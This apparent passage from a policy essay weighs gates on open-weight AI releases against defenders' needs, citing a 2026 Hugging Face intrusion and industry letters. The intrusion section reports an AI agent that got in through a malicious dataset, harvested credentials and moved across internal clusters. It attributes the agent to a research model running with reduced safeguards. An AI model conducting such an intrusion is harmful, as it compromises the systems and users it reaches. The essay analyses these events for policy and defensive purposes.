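Commey also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. That assumption fails for a foreign open-weight release, since both can download it on the same day. This weakens the substitution argument, because if a comparable open-weight model is coming soon, defenders won't wait long for it either. Defenders are at the greatest disadvantage when nobody publishes such a model and attackers have to steal or distil one.

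The exception is a defender who is barred from using the substitute. A federal contractor under a ban on Chinese models would have to wait for an American one, while a criminal could download GLM or Kimi immediately. An American gate combined with a procurement ban could therefore give attackers the advantage over defenders that opponents of a gate predict.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best real example of restrictions hurting a defender. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacking agent got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The response team first tried hosted models, whose safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later identified those models as Anthropic's.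 The team then used GLM-5.2 and finished an analysis in hours that would usually take days.

If a gate had kept GLM-5.2 private until the autumn, the team would have had only a weaker model to use in the middle of an attack. Yet even a sensible gate might have blocked it, since it was the most capable open-weight model for hacking at the time, although it was well behind the best hosted models.

Still, this is a single incident, and nobody ran the same records through other models, so it's unknown how much GLM-5.2 in particular contributed. It's also unknown how often hosted models refuse to help defenders. The case also provides little evidence about whether open weights make attacks more likely. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was an internal research model running with reduced safeguards, which was neither downloadable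 nor available to ordinary customers. A heading in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the guardrails on its public services would have detected the activity as unsafe. If so, the kind of monitoring that hindered the defenders could also have caught the attacker.

Providers can address refusals without publishing weights. OpenAI later brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, and Commey suggests an emergency mode for responders whose identity the provider has checked. With either arrangement, responders would still have to send the stolen credentials outside the victim's servers. A self-hosted model avoids that, and a developer could license one privately to incident responders. Hugging Face advised defenders to keep a capable self-hosted model ready, and said the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models."

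### Whether defenders can use a delay

A few months' delay helps only if defenders use it. Commey gives a formula for the chance that a defender with early access gets protection working before an attacker finds a substitute and before the weights come out. In the baseline case, defenders take about five months on average to put protection in place. A two-week head start, like the one Z.AI allowed for GLM-5.3, succeeds about 9% of the time. The success rate rises to about 32% with two months and about 60% with six. Even an unlimited head start would succeed only 72% of the time, because some attackers would find a substitute first.

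A partial gate on Alder-5 would have roughly the effect described in the two-month case. If the authority refused the model in March and a foreign rival published a comparable one in May, a defender using the hosted version would have about a one-in-three chance of being ready. This gain is modest, but it might justify inconveniencing other users for two months.

Some evidence suggests that defenders use early access. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected firms access to Claude Mythos Preview while the model remained hosted. According to a summary carried by Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, the paper compares 13 of these firms with 267 Chinese technology firms that had no access. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws. The increase was only about 40% when they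 were compared with 26 large firms outside China, which is probably the fairer comparison. Anthropic chose the participants, and the disclosed flaws may not have been repaired. The result still counts against the claim that keeping a model hosted always weakens defence, but it is weaker evidence about small organisations, which were not invited.

Delay is harder to justify for biological risks. Amodei worries in the Anthropic post that a sufficiently capable model could help people turn viruses into weapons quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years, so two extra months would barely help anyone prepare. Refusing Alder-5 would be meant to keep its capabilities away from most people altogether, and a gate that binds only some developers can do that only until someone else releases a model with the same capabilities.

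### The July letter and the replies to it

Kimi K3's launch and talk of American restrictions on Chinese models prompted an industry campaign. On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. OpenAI and Google signed within about a day, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, and Amazon signed later. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign.

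The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argue that prohibition is the wrong response. Defenders, they say, need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and many independent teams will find more flaws than one company can. They also warn that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. This last argument is the strongest, since Fable 5's customers lost the model within hours in June because of one government letter, and Hugging Face found its hosted models useless when it needed them most. The signatories are less convincing when they praise protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", because nobody can recall released weights, so waiting for a demonstrated harm means acting too late.

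The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, goes further and considers government restriction a greater danger at present than open models. It fears that officials would gain power over access to information and that American developers would lose ground abroad. It cites a January 2026 study in which open models reached more than 90% of closed models' capabilities. That makes them more valuable to honest users, as Cato says, but also to attackers. Cato also mentions the Hugging Face attack as a case where openness helped, though it wrongly names Claude as the attacker.

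Amodei answered the letter three days after it appeared. In the Anthropic post, he denies that the company ever sought a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thinks a ban on American companies using Chinese models would not address his concern, because the people he worries about are not legitimate American businesses. But he rejects the assumption that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more. He instead favours mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, with an exemption for less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities.

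Amodei adds that the testing would have to be global, including China, to be effective. This concedes much to the substitution argument. He also wants to determine through testing whether open models are riskier. That position is in some tension with a later remark by Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, who said open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*.

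Companies on both sides of the debate have money at stake. ComplexDiscovery points out that Nvidia sells the hardware on which people run their own models, while Anthropic earns its income from hosted ones. According to Commey, a company that profits from restricted access may restrict too much, and one that wins users by publishing its models may publish too much, because other people bear the harm.

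Both camps oppose a ban on open weights as a category, but they disagree mainly about what should happen to a model that tests badly. MacCarthy, who also opposes a general ban, argues most directly that safety reviews have no force unless a model that fails them is banned.

### Small risks that add up

Even if every developer is right that its own release adds little risk, the total can still become large, as Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report*. This can happen within months. In 2026, the best open-weight score on ExploitBench rose from 24% in June to 32% in July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). GLM-5.3 raised it to 54% in August, by Z.AI's own measurement. Kimi K3's release added only 8 points, but it also cut GLM-5.3's lead over the best downloadable rival from 30 points to 22, which made the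 later release look less serious.

If each release improved only slightly on the last, none would stand out. The invented virology test has an absolute limit of 60 and a marginal limit of 5 points above the best downloadable rival. If the best downloadable model scores 45 and five developers in turn each release one that scores 4 points higher than the last, the best score reaches 65. A marginal standard would allow all five releases, although the last two exceed the absolute limit. Each developer could truthfully say that blocking its model alone would achieve little.

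An absolute limit would stop a country's own developers at 60, and they would lose users to foreign competitors who continue past it. Whether the limit makes the world safer depends on whose releases are advancing open-weight capabilities. The leading American open-weight model is about three months behind the leading Chinese one, so an American gate on open weights would currently slow that advance very little, while a Chinese gate would slow it considerably.
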